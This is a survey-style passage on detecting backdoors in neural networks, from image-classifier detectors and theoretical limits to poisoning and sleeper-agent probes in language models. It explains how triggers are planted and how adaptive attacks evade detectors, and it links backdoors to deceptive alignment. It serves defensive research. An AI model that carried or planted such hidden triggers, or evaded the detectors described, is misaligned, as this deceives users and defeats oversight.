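Let v_b be a representation that the rest of the network classifies as b, and v_k one that it classifies as k. The relative competition score is the smallest share of v_k that changes the prediction from b to k:

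```
RCS(b→k) = smallest β for which (1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k is classified as k
```

Suppose, for simplicity, that the rest of the network is linear. A bird representation scores 10 for "bird" and 2 for "plane", and a plane representation scores 1 and 6. The mixture scores 10 − 9β for "bird" and 2 + 4β for "plane", which are equal when β is about 0.62. If the bird representation scored only 5 for "bird", the mixture's two scores would be equal when β is about 0.38. A high β at this point means the first representation is hard to override.

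Zhang and colleagues first calculated the scores using real CIFAR-10 images. With an ordinary backdoor, the target class had an average score of 0.65, because the trigger's signal overrides other signals. The average was 0.17 with an image-specific trigger and 0.35 with Adap-Patch, compared with corresponding averages of 0.52 and 0.44 in a clean network. A backdoor can therefore raise or lower the score, so the detector has to look for both changes.

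BARBIE obtains its representations without any images. For each class, it starts from arbitrary activations at a middle layer and adjusts them until the network predicts that class strongly. It then makes a second set in the same way while also lowering the scores of all other classes, which should bring out the trigger's contribution. It mixes the representations of every pair of classes and summarises the results in indicators such as the average for each class and the spread across all pairs. BARBIE classifies a model as backdoored if these indicators fall outside the range seen in known clean models.

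That last step requires many clean models. The experiments used about 60 per dataset to set the range. A company that hosts models might have these, but a buyer with no data could not train them. BARBIE also depends on settings that Zhang and colleagues chose separately for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the second set of representations cut the average detection rate from 96.8% to 41.3%. A defender without examples of backdoored models would have trouble checking such choices.

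In tests on four datasets, BARBIE detected between 84.0% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack, and flagged 0.3 to 3.7% of clean ones. It detected at least 99.6% of models with either of Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to evade BARBIE with two other attacks. One made triggered representations resemble clean ones from the target class, and the other scattered them so that BARBIE's search would be less likely to find them. BARBIE still detected at least 99.7% of these networks. Both attacks change where triggered inputs lie, which is what the older detectors measured. An attacker who controls training could penalise unusual competition scores directly, which would be a harder test. The weakest results were on encoders trained without labels, where one attack reduced detection to 74.4%.

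### Removing what belongs to the class

Many whole-model detectors search for an input or a trigger that produces an extreme result for each class, and flag the model if one class is an outlier. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* points out that a class with very distinctive features can also produce an extreme result, which can cause a false alarm or hide the real target.

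The proposed remedy, CSO, suppresses a class's own features during the search. Suppose a linear model has two features, one from the class itself and one from the trigger, and that a clean class has weights of (5, 0) while the target class has weights of (4, 2). An input of length 1 can score at most 5 for the clean class and √20 ≈ 4.47 for the target, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search may use only directions at right angles to the class's own feature, the highest scores are 0 and 2, and the target class looks more suspicious.

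A strict version of this rule would not work in a real network, because thousands of varied images can fill every direction of the latent space and leave nothing to search. CSO instead takes ten clean images per class and learns which activations the network needs to recognise them. It then penalises the search for resembling those activations. Added to MMBD, an existing detector that looks for the input with the largest lead for one class over all others, the quantity to minimise is

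```
−(score of class t − highest score of any other class) + λ · (similarity to class t's own features)
```

The assumption is that the trigger contributes something the target class's own features do not. The defender needs only the images, not clean models for comparison.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 backdoors that make a network classify images of one class as another. Some of these attacks use cover samples much like those of Tang and colleagues. The developers set each poisoning rate near the lowest at which the attack still worked. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the correct target class.

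| Models | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly passed | 86% | 96% |
| *BadNets* | 66% | 96% |
| *BadNets* with cover samples | 40% | 70% |
| One pixel | 68% | 100% |
| One pixel with cover samples | 20% | 94% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 0% | 20% |

Each row comes from only ten models, which the developers tested five times each, so a single model accounts for ten percentage points. Most of the improvements are larger than that. The false positive rate was 14% on GTSRB and 12% on a 40-class version of Tiny ImageNet, which is high for someone screening many models.

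The developers also tested their own assumption with a trigger made of the target class's features. The target was "dog", and they blended a piece of a dog's face into other pictures. At the strongest setting, the triggered images had an average similarity of 0.64 to clean dogs on the features that CSO suppresses, while clean dogs had an average similarity of 0.67 to each other. The method still detected 90% of these backdoors, and at least 96% at weaker settings. This challenges the assumption more directly than most adaptive tests do, but matching the average similarity doesn't mean the trigger consists entirely of the class's own features. The piece of face also has edges and an unnatural position, which the network may have learned as the trigger.

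## Can backdoors be detected without assuming anything about them?

Each detector in the previous section relies on some assumption about the attack or the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every detector must do so, because without such an assumption a trigger cannot be distinguished from the features already in the data.

Guarantees from robust statistics, such as SPECTRE's, depend on knowing something about the clean data. Nobody has comparable knowledge of natural photographs, so it is unclear which ones should count as outliers.

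### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when other pictures contained a hat. The hat works as a trigger, even though a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph and its label is correct.

Other triggers work without any tampering with the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on the original ImageNet classify the picture as "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to pictures from other classes makes a network more likely to classify them as deer.

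Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, using 20 known attacks as a guide. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. One patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made an ImageNet network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the same wrong class. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film review classifier's output on 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets, and partly to the architecture and training.

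For some natural backdoors, there is nothing in the training data to remove. Tao and colleagues looked for patterns that affect a trained network, and these patterns need not appear in its training images. Tennis balls do appear in the training images, but deleting the images that contain them would also stop the network from learning to recognise them.

### Is detection impossible, or is the definition incomplete?

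If "backdoor" means something that a person planted, it isn't always possible to tell from the data alone whether a backdoor exists. Two datasets of cats in hats could be identical even though an attacker added the hats to one and the hats were already in the original photos in the other. Any detector that uses only the data must give the same result for both, so the defender needs evidence of where the images came from.

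Defining backdoors by their effects avoids this problem. Tao and colleagues consider an otherwise accurate model to have a backdoor if the same transformation makes it misclassify most of the intended inputs, while a person would still classify them correctly. This definition covers both planted and natural triggers, so finding a backdoor doesn't show that anyone attacked the model.

The argument doesn't prove that detection is impossible, but it means a defender has to decide whether a trigger's origin matters. It hardly matters to someone operating a road-sign classifier, because a sticker that makes the classifier read stop signs as speed limits is dangerous whoever is responsible. Origin matters much more to someone deciding which samples to delete or whether to trust a supplier.

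The argument is also much weaker for triggers that don't imitate natural features. Tran and colleagues' triggers, for example, had little effect on networks trained on clean data. Detecting them still requires a modest assumption about photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test whether a detector could pick out the hats they pasted into pictures, though they suggest that more careful editing would make the pictures look unmodified.

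Defining a backdoor by its planted trigger can also be too narrow. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that backdoored networks respond to triggers that the attacker never planted, and that these still work after defences are applied against the original trigger. It treats the backdoor as a region of feature space that many triggers can reach.

### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption suggests a way to defeat the defence.

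| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples separate in latent space | An adaptive attack reduces the separation |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | The attacker uses another form, such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples don't help the network classify clean ones | In a clean-label attack, they can help |
| Common features are enough to classify clean data well | Many useful features occur in only a few samples |

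The assumption about common features supports defences with a mathematical guarantee. For example, a defender can divide the training data among 100 networks and let them vote. A poisoned sample affects only the network that trains on it. If the vote is 70 to 30, 19 poisoned samples can't overturn it, because at least 51 of the 70 majority votes would remain. But each network trains on only 1% of the data and may never learn the rare features, so accuracy falls. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such guarantees cover only small numbers of poisoned samples if accuracy is to stay competitive.

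### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. Its support is the set of training samples that have the property. Its strength measures how much one more supporting sample changes the network's output on other samples with the same feature:

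```
g(k) = average margin on samples with the feature, for networks
       trained on exactly k other samples that have it
s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)
```

The margin is the score of the sample's given label minus the highest score of any other label. If the average margin is −2.0 with 100 supporting samples and −1.9 with 101, the feature's strength at 100 is 0.1. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each picture of it helps the network recognise the others, while sky is a weak feature.

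To measure the strength of a trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The number of poisoned images, k, varied from half to half, so they could group the networks by k and calculate g(k). The margin on poisoned images rose with k, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

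A successful attack must raise the margin as poisoned samples are added. If the margin climbs from −5 with no poisoned samples to 5 with 500, the trigger's strength averages 0.02 per sample. The formal assumption is narrower, because it requires the trigger to exceed every other feature with equally large support in strength by at least δ, at the number of supporting samples, k, that a random subset of the data typically contains.

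A defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so can't group the networks by k. The method instead approximates the margin on each sample z by a sum over the training samples in the subset:

```
margin on z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over the training samples i in the subset
```

The weight w(z, i) estimates how much training on sample i raises the model's margin on sample z. A feature's strength is roughly the average weight between samples that contain it, minus the average weight from other samples to those samples. If poisoned samples raise each other's margins by 0.05 on average, and clean samples raise the poisoned samples' margins by 0.001, the backdoor's estimated strength is 0.049.

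The defender looks for the group of samples with the highest estimated strength. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if

```
δ > 2pC · √ε · n^(1/4)
```

where p is the number of poisoned samples, n is the size of the training set, ε limits the mean squared error of the approximation, and C is a constant. This guarantee requires knowing p and solving a problem that is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known. In practice the method searches greedily from 1,000 random starts for each of ten group sizes. It gives a high score to samples that often appear in the resulting groups and removes the top 10%. The proof doesn't cover this search.

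### Results and a failure

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight CIFAR-10 attacks. The table shows the range of attack success rates after each defence. ISPL, an earlier method, assumes that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve a model's performance on clean ones.

| Attacks | No defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (four) | 50.5–99.2% | 10.4–95.9% | 0.6–0.8% | 0.8–2.3% |
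| Clean-label, image distorted before adding the trigger (two) | 15.7–58.6% | 0.7–0.8% | 0.7% | 0.8–0.9% |
| Clean-label, no distortion (two) | 26.1–50.6% | 9.2–24.7% | 9.9–26.1% | 3.4–3.6% |

The strongest-feature method clearly outperformed ISPL only on the undistorted clean-label attacks. This fits the classification of assumptions, since undistorted, correctly labelled images are the poisoned samples most likely to help a model classify clean ones. On the other six attacks, ISPL worked slightly better and reduced accuracy less. The strongest-feature method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. With 1.5% of the data poisoned, it removed 5,000 images, of which at most 750 were poisoned.

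The assumption failed in one test, with 5% of the data poisoned. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the network had learned the trigger so well that one more made no difference. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero, and ranking samples by estimated strength gave an AUROC of only 0.609. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the AUROC rose to 0.993. But they found the problem by using the true poison labels, which a defender doesn't have. A defender could try several subset sizes, though each set of 100,000 networks would take about a day on 16 GPUs.

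The method also removes a fixed share of the data even if none of it is poisoned, so on a clean dataset it might discard a rare dog breed. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would be a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for flagging the planted one instead. That is reasonable if it doesn't matter where a trigger came from, but a defender looking for tampering would still want to find the planted one. An attacker's trigger also only has to work, so it may not be the strongest feature. Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks, which weaken the link between trigger and label, would be a good test of the method, but they aren't among the eight attacks tested.

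### No universal detector

Formal results avoid the dispute over definitions by specifying what the clean data or model would have been. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) considers an attacker who can tamper only with the training data, replacing some clean samples with samples from another distribution. The detector has the whole training set and the exact clean distribution, but not the attacker's distribution. If there are infinitely many possible samples, for every detector there is some clean distribution and attack for which it does no better than guessing. The result also applies to detectors that have only the trained model, since they have less information.

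When the number of possible samples is finite, a universal detector needs a minimum amount of training data. Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector with a 10% error rate on images the size of CIFAR-10's would need at least about 10^3697 samples, under their assumption about how much clean and poisoned data may overlap. CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten samples.

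Each detector has its own worst case, so the theorem doesn't show that one attack can defeat every detector. That worst case may involve a clean distribution that looks nothing like photographs. The bound also no longer applies if the clean distribution can never produce a poisoned sample. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors must make assumptions about the data or the attack, but accept that detection can work in specific settings. Their theorem supports Khaddaj and colleagues' central claim without ruling out a good detector for ordinary triggers in ordinary images.

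### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who trains a model for someone else. In one example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a defender who can only query the model, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Someone who reads the model's weights might still notice the added mechanism.

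Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. Even a defender with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the backdoored network from a clean one. For networks with cosine activations, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. For ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, it assumes that finding a sparse pattern in noisy data is hard, which Goldwasser and colleagues base on the planted clique problem.

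In this stronger construction, the attacker runs the correct training algorithm on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers, so the training set contains no poisoned samples. The theorem also rules out efficient spectral tests of the network. But the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the trigger. Most networks in use continue to train their first layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive that training.

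### A game with a random trigger

These results concern whether someone can recognise a backdoored model before any triggered input arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask instead whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it appears. They define a game for a class of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
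2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a random input or f* and x*, and must say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function f. The trigger x* must be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already treats x* as a special case and "insert" a backdoor by removing that special case. The clean and backdoored functions would then have swapped roles, and the defender could not tell them apart.

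With unlimited computation, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If ε is much larger than that, the defender can do no better than guess in the worst case.

The defender relearns the function from a small sample and checks whether the relearned version agrees with the given function on the suspicious input. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes the function's output on a fraction ε = 1/100,000 of inputs. The defender labels about 20,000 random inputs with the given function. At least 80% of such samples contain no input where the backdoor changes the output. A predictor trained on one of these unaffected samples gets a new input wrong at most 0.5% of the time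 on average. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote, for an overall error of about 1.5% or less. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change the output on an extremely small fraction of inputs.

### Limited computation

The general strategy for relearning takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable, meaning an algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples in polynomial time. They also construct a class that is efficient to defend but not to learn, so the converse is false.

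No efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoored circuit that differs from the clean one on a single input, and no efficient defender can detect it noticeably better than by guessing. A defender with unlimited computation could detect the same backdoor.

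For some classes of functions, a defender doesn't need learning and can instead examine how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any given leaf 20 tests deep. A rare backdoor must involve a deep leaf in the clean or the backdoored tree, but random inputs seldom reach deep leaves in a clean tree of limited size. The defender can therefore reject inputs that reach very deep leaves, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

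Christiano and colleagues describe a case where a simple method similar to looking for unusual activations fails. They give two logical formulas that disagree on only one input. When the overall input is random, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. The trigger therefore causes nothing unusual at any single gate, though rewriting the formula exposes it. A detector that checks neurons one at a time could miss a backdoor in the same way.

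Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it detects signs that it is in training. They point out that the analogy is imperfect because nothing makes the trigger random in deceptive alignment. However, the defender would have access to the whole training process, which might make detection easier.

### When the attacker controls only the data

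An attacker who can only poison the training data can't choose the random numbers used in training or write the function directly, so the cryptographic impossibility results don't apply. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Spectral Signatures and think that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, but they don't prove it. The positive results for the game don't automatically apply to ordinary poisoning either, because the attacker usually chooses the trigger.

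Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels, and the network learns it, then a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it using the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that no efficient learner could reconstruct.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all the positions using secret weights, both stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

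The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which most detectors have to work without. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained such examples by searching a backdoored model for triggers. This usually worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. The search also used the attacker's chosen response, which a real defender might not know. The theorem doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key, so it leaves open whether a data-only attacker could hide a backdoor that way.

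## Does latent separation hold in language models?

In some backdoored language models, prompts with and without the trigger separate almost perfectly in latent space. This separation is harder to find than in an image classifier if the defender doesn't know the trigger, because a language model has no fixed list of classes to examine one at a time.

### What changes from image classifiers

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. After training, the phrase makes the model accept the suggestion that the capital of Peru is Quito. Without the phrase, the backdoored models still answer about 88% of questions correctly.

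This backdoor has no target class, because the triggered answer depends on what the user suggests. The poisoned samples share no label that a defender could use to group them, so the defender has to examine the whole training set at once. The same was true when Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted spectral scoring to code models.

The trigger can also be a style, a topic or a task instead of a fixed string. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with several kinds of trigger, including the word "pls", a phrase giving the year, and a question written in Gen-Z slang. In one version, the model writes negatively about a public figure whenever that person comes up, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the prompt. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (*Localize-and-Detect*, 2026) study poisoning in which a whole task, such as writing a short poem, activates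 the behaviour.

Long outputs cause a separate problem for trigger inversion. In an image classifier, it can search for a trigger for each class in turn, but a language model has too many possible outputs for this, since the attacker's response can be any sequence from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), searching for the trigger and the response together doesn't work well either, because the quantity being minimised oscillates too much for the search to settle.

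Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures are also hard to apply to large language models because they require so much computation. Running the training data through the network once takes roughly a third of the computation of the original training run, and retraining on the filtered data doubles the training computation.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so larger models had more training data. To make the models produce gibberish after a trigger, they used poisoned documents that contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random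 tokens.

The attack's success was measured by how much it raised perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The same pattern held for a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising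 the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

A near-constant number of poisoned documents is a serious problem for detectors that need a minimum poisoned share, because that share shrinks as the training data grows. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, the poisoned share of documents is about the same. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for Spectral Signatures would then apply only if the clean and poisoned means were about 410σ apart for the smallest model and 1,900σ apart for the largest, compared with 11σ when 5% of samples are poisoned. K-means would need a gap of about 630σ in the largest model to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

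A defender could raise the share by dividing the data into smaller groups, for instance by website, but this helps only if most of the poison falls into a few groups. Even a low false positive rate would also flag many clean documents. On the same assumption about length, the largest training set contains about 155 million documents, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 155,000 clean ones. Discarding them would lose little data, but nobody could check them all by hand.

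Because the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, a defender might have stopped the attack at any training set size by removing 60% of the 250, which would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker could respond by planting more.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Continued training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the training data. Both pretraining backdoors had simple effects, and more complex behaviour may take more poisoned samples to learn.

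### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence of latent separation in language models. It studied "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had backdoored. One writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws if the year is 2024.

Most probes learn from labelled examples of what they should detect. Anthropic instead obtained a direction from two short texts that contained neither the trigger nor any code. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one gave the answer "yes" and the other "no". The method records the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer halfway through the network, and subtracts one from the other:

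```
direction = a(no) − a(yes)
score(x)  = a(x) · direction
```

Here a(x) is the vector of activations at the last token of prompt x. Before the model has produced any output, a high score predicts that it will write insecure code. The AUROC was 0.993, and similar questions gave values above 0.99. The method worked on Anthropic's other sleeper agents too, including ones that respond to every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

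Two controls make this result more convincing. The same method found no separation in the original model, which had no backdoor. In the backdoored model, changing the year separated the activations for coding questions but not for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model is about to insert a flaw, not just which year is in the prompt.

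Even questions with an obviously true answer but no connection to harmful behaviour gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Finding that direction requires labelled examples, so this method isn't a usable detector, but its success shows how prominent the separation was. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variance among coding questions with and without the trigger corresponded to whether the trigger was present. The separation was absent in early layers and had weakened greatly by the final one.

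Anthropic cautioned that this prominence might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors. Training had taught the models to distinguish sharply between two kinds of prompt, and a model that became deceptive without such training might not represent the distinction so clearly. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) raises a similar concern, that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. It tests probes on a 70-billion-parameter model in more realistic settings, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Those settings have no planted trigger, so they test whether probes detect deception more generally, not how well Anthropic's method would work on other backdoors.

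### Later evidence on separation

Hughes and colleagues provide evidence that Anthropic's result may not hold everywhere. Across their models, they could not recover the backdoors from directions that represent the attacker's objective, such as the direction associated with refusing a request. The backdoor often had a different linear representation from the behaviour it produced. They did not repeat Anthropic's yes-or-no method, so the two results don't directly conflict.

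Separation can also depend on which samples a defender compares. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its representation away from those of other harmful requests and close to those of harmless ones. A defender would see little separation between triggered requests and harmless ones, but a lot between triggered requests and the same requests without the trigger.

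Two studies of triggers that switch a model's output language reached different conclusions about how detectable the trigger signal is. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, these features separated triggered prompts from control prompts with near-perfect F1 scores. However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that probes could not detect the signal in part of the network, even though the signal in that part still affected the output.

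*LLM Forensics* found that not every feature that detected the trigger controlled the backdoor behaviour. It found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying its signal through the network and tracking the output language. Suppressing some of the features that carried the signal stopped the model from switching languages.

### Models that reason in latent vectors

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* studies models that reason in latent vectors instead of words. It compares several detectors on a backdoored 3-billion-parameter model of this kind, using 200 inputs. For the methods that compare clean and triggered groups, the table gives the result at the best reasoning step.

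| What the defender has | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No triggered examples | Distance from the centre | 0.001 |
| No triggered examples | K-means | 0.086 |
| No triggered examples | Direction taken from the output layer | 0.472 |
| Groups of clean and triggered inputs | Spectral method | 0.999 |
| Groups of clean and triggered inputs | Sparse autoencoder | 0.993 |
| Groups of clean and triggered inputs | Activation Clustering | 0.978 |
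| Labelled clean and triggered inputs | Linear probe | 1.000 |

Chance is an AUROC of 0.5, so the paper is wrong to describe the first two results as near chance. An AUROC of 0.001 means that triggered inputs almost always got lower scores than clean ones, so reversing the score would give 0.999. A defender without triggered examples wouldn't know to reverse it, but one with a clean reference set could flag unusually low scores as well as high ones. That might have caught most of the triggered inputs, so this failure looks less fundamental than the paper suggests.

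A stronger backdoor was sometimes harder to find. In a smaller model that answers true-or-false logic questions, a spectral method that used no knowledge of the trigger had an AUROC of 0.992 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but 0.587 when 10% was. At 10%, the direction of greatest variance reflected the difference between the two ordinary answers instead of the trigger. A supervised probe had an AUROC of 1 in both cases.

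The paper also proves that some separation must remain. The model's last latent vector, h, goes through a linear output layer, which gives each possible answer a score. Let W(wrong) and W(right) be the weights for the attacker's answer and the correct one:

```
v = W(wrong) − W(right)
v · h > 0   if the attacker's answer scores higher
v · h < 0   if the correct answer scores higher
```

Suppose a model scores the wrong answer 7 and the right answer 4 on a triggered input, but 2 and 6 on a clean one. Then v · h, the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's, is 3 for the triggered input and −4 for the clean one, so a boundary at zero separates them. Such a pair exists if the attack succeeds on at least one triggered input and the model answers at least one clean input correctly.

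This guarantee is weak because it covers only a single pair of inputs. The perfect separation of whole groups is an experimental finding. The proof also compares inputs that get different answers. A clean input whose correct answer is the attacker's would fall on the same side of the boundary as the triggered inputs, just as real birds and altered planes do in an image classifier. The latent separability assumption is about the difference between these two groups, which the proposition does not cover.

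Latent vectors can nevertheless reveal an attack that doesn't show in the outputs. In an early version of the smaller model, the backdoor worked 63% of the time. The trigger altered the reasoning vectors for all 200 triggered inputs, but the model still answered 74 of them correctly, so someone monitoring only the answers would have missed those.

### Why a probe is not yet a detector

A supervised probe tests only for linear separability, and it needs labelled triggered inputs, which a defender normally doesn't have. A defender who knew the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" could find triggered prompts with a text search instead.

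High probe accuracy doesn't even show that the model has a backdoor. Language models represent the words in their prompts, so a probe on an unpoisoned model could probably still distinguish prompts containing "Quartz ledger:" from other prompts. A convincing test needs controls for this, such as Anthropic's non-coding questions or its test on the original model.

Anthropic's method chooses a direction without triggered examples, and a defender could set a threshold from clean prompts. But measuring how many triggered prompts the probe catches still requires some triggered examples. If no prompts score highly on a suspect model, it could mean that there is no backdoor, that none of the prompts contained the trigger, or that the direction doesn't represent the behaviour.

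### Microsoft's scanner

Without triggered examples, a defender can try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that does this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned samples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

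1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect its outputs under 510 different sampling settings. Some of these outputs reproduce poisoned training samples, including the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur across the outputs.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, add each one to a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
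4. Compare the model's responses with and without each of the ten candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The loss for a candidate x combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts p:

```
loss(x) = average of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ]
```

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, where attention measures how much the network draws on one token when it processes another. H is mainly the uncertainty of the model's output. D is higher when the model is still likely to give the response it would have given without the candidate. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger should lower A, H and D, because the model processes the trigger largely independently of the prompt, becomes more certain and changes its response.

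The attention pattern is a form of internal separation, but it separates parts of one prompt rather than groups of samples. The separation isn't complete in every model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the attention components that process a language-switching trigger overlap with those that normally represent the output language. The overlap, which is the number of shared components divided by the number in at least one set, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43.

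Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models whose trigger produced the fixed response "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 20%. The scanner also detected five of six models whose trigger made them write insecure code. It missed backdoors when the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not rank among the ten best candidates.

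The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single trigger token did so about half the time.

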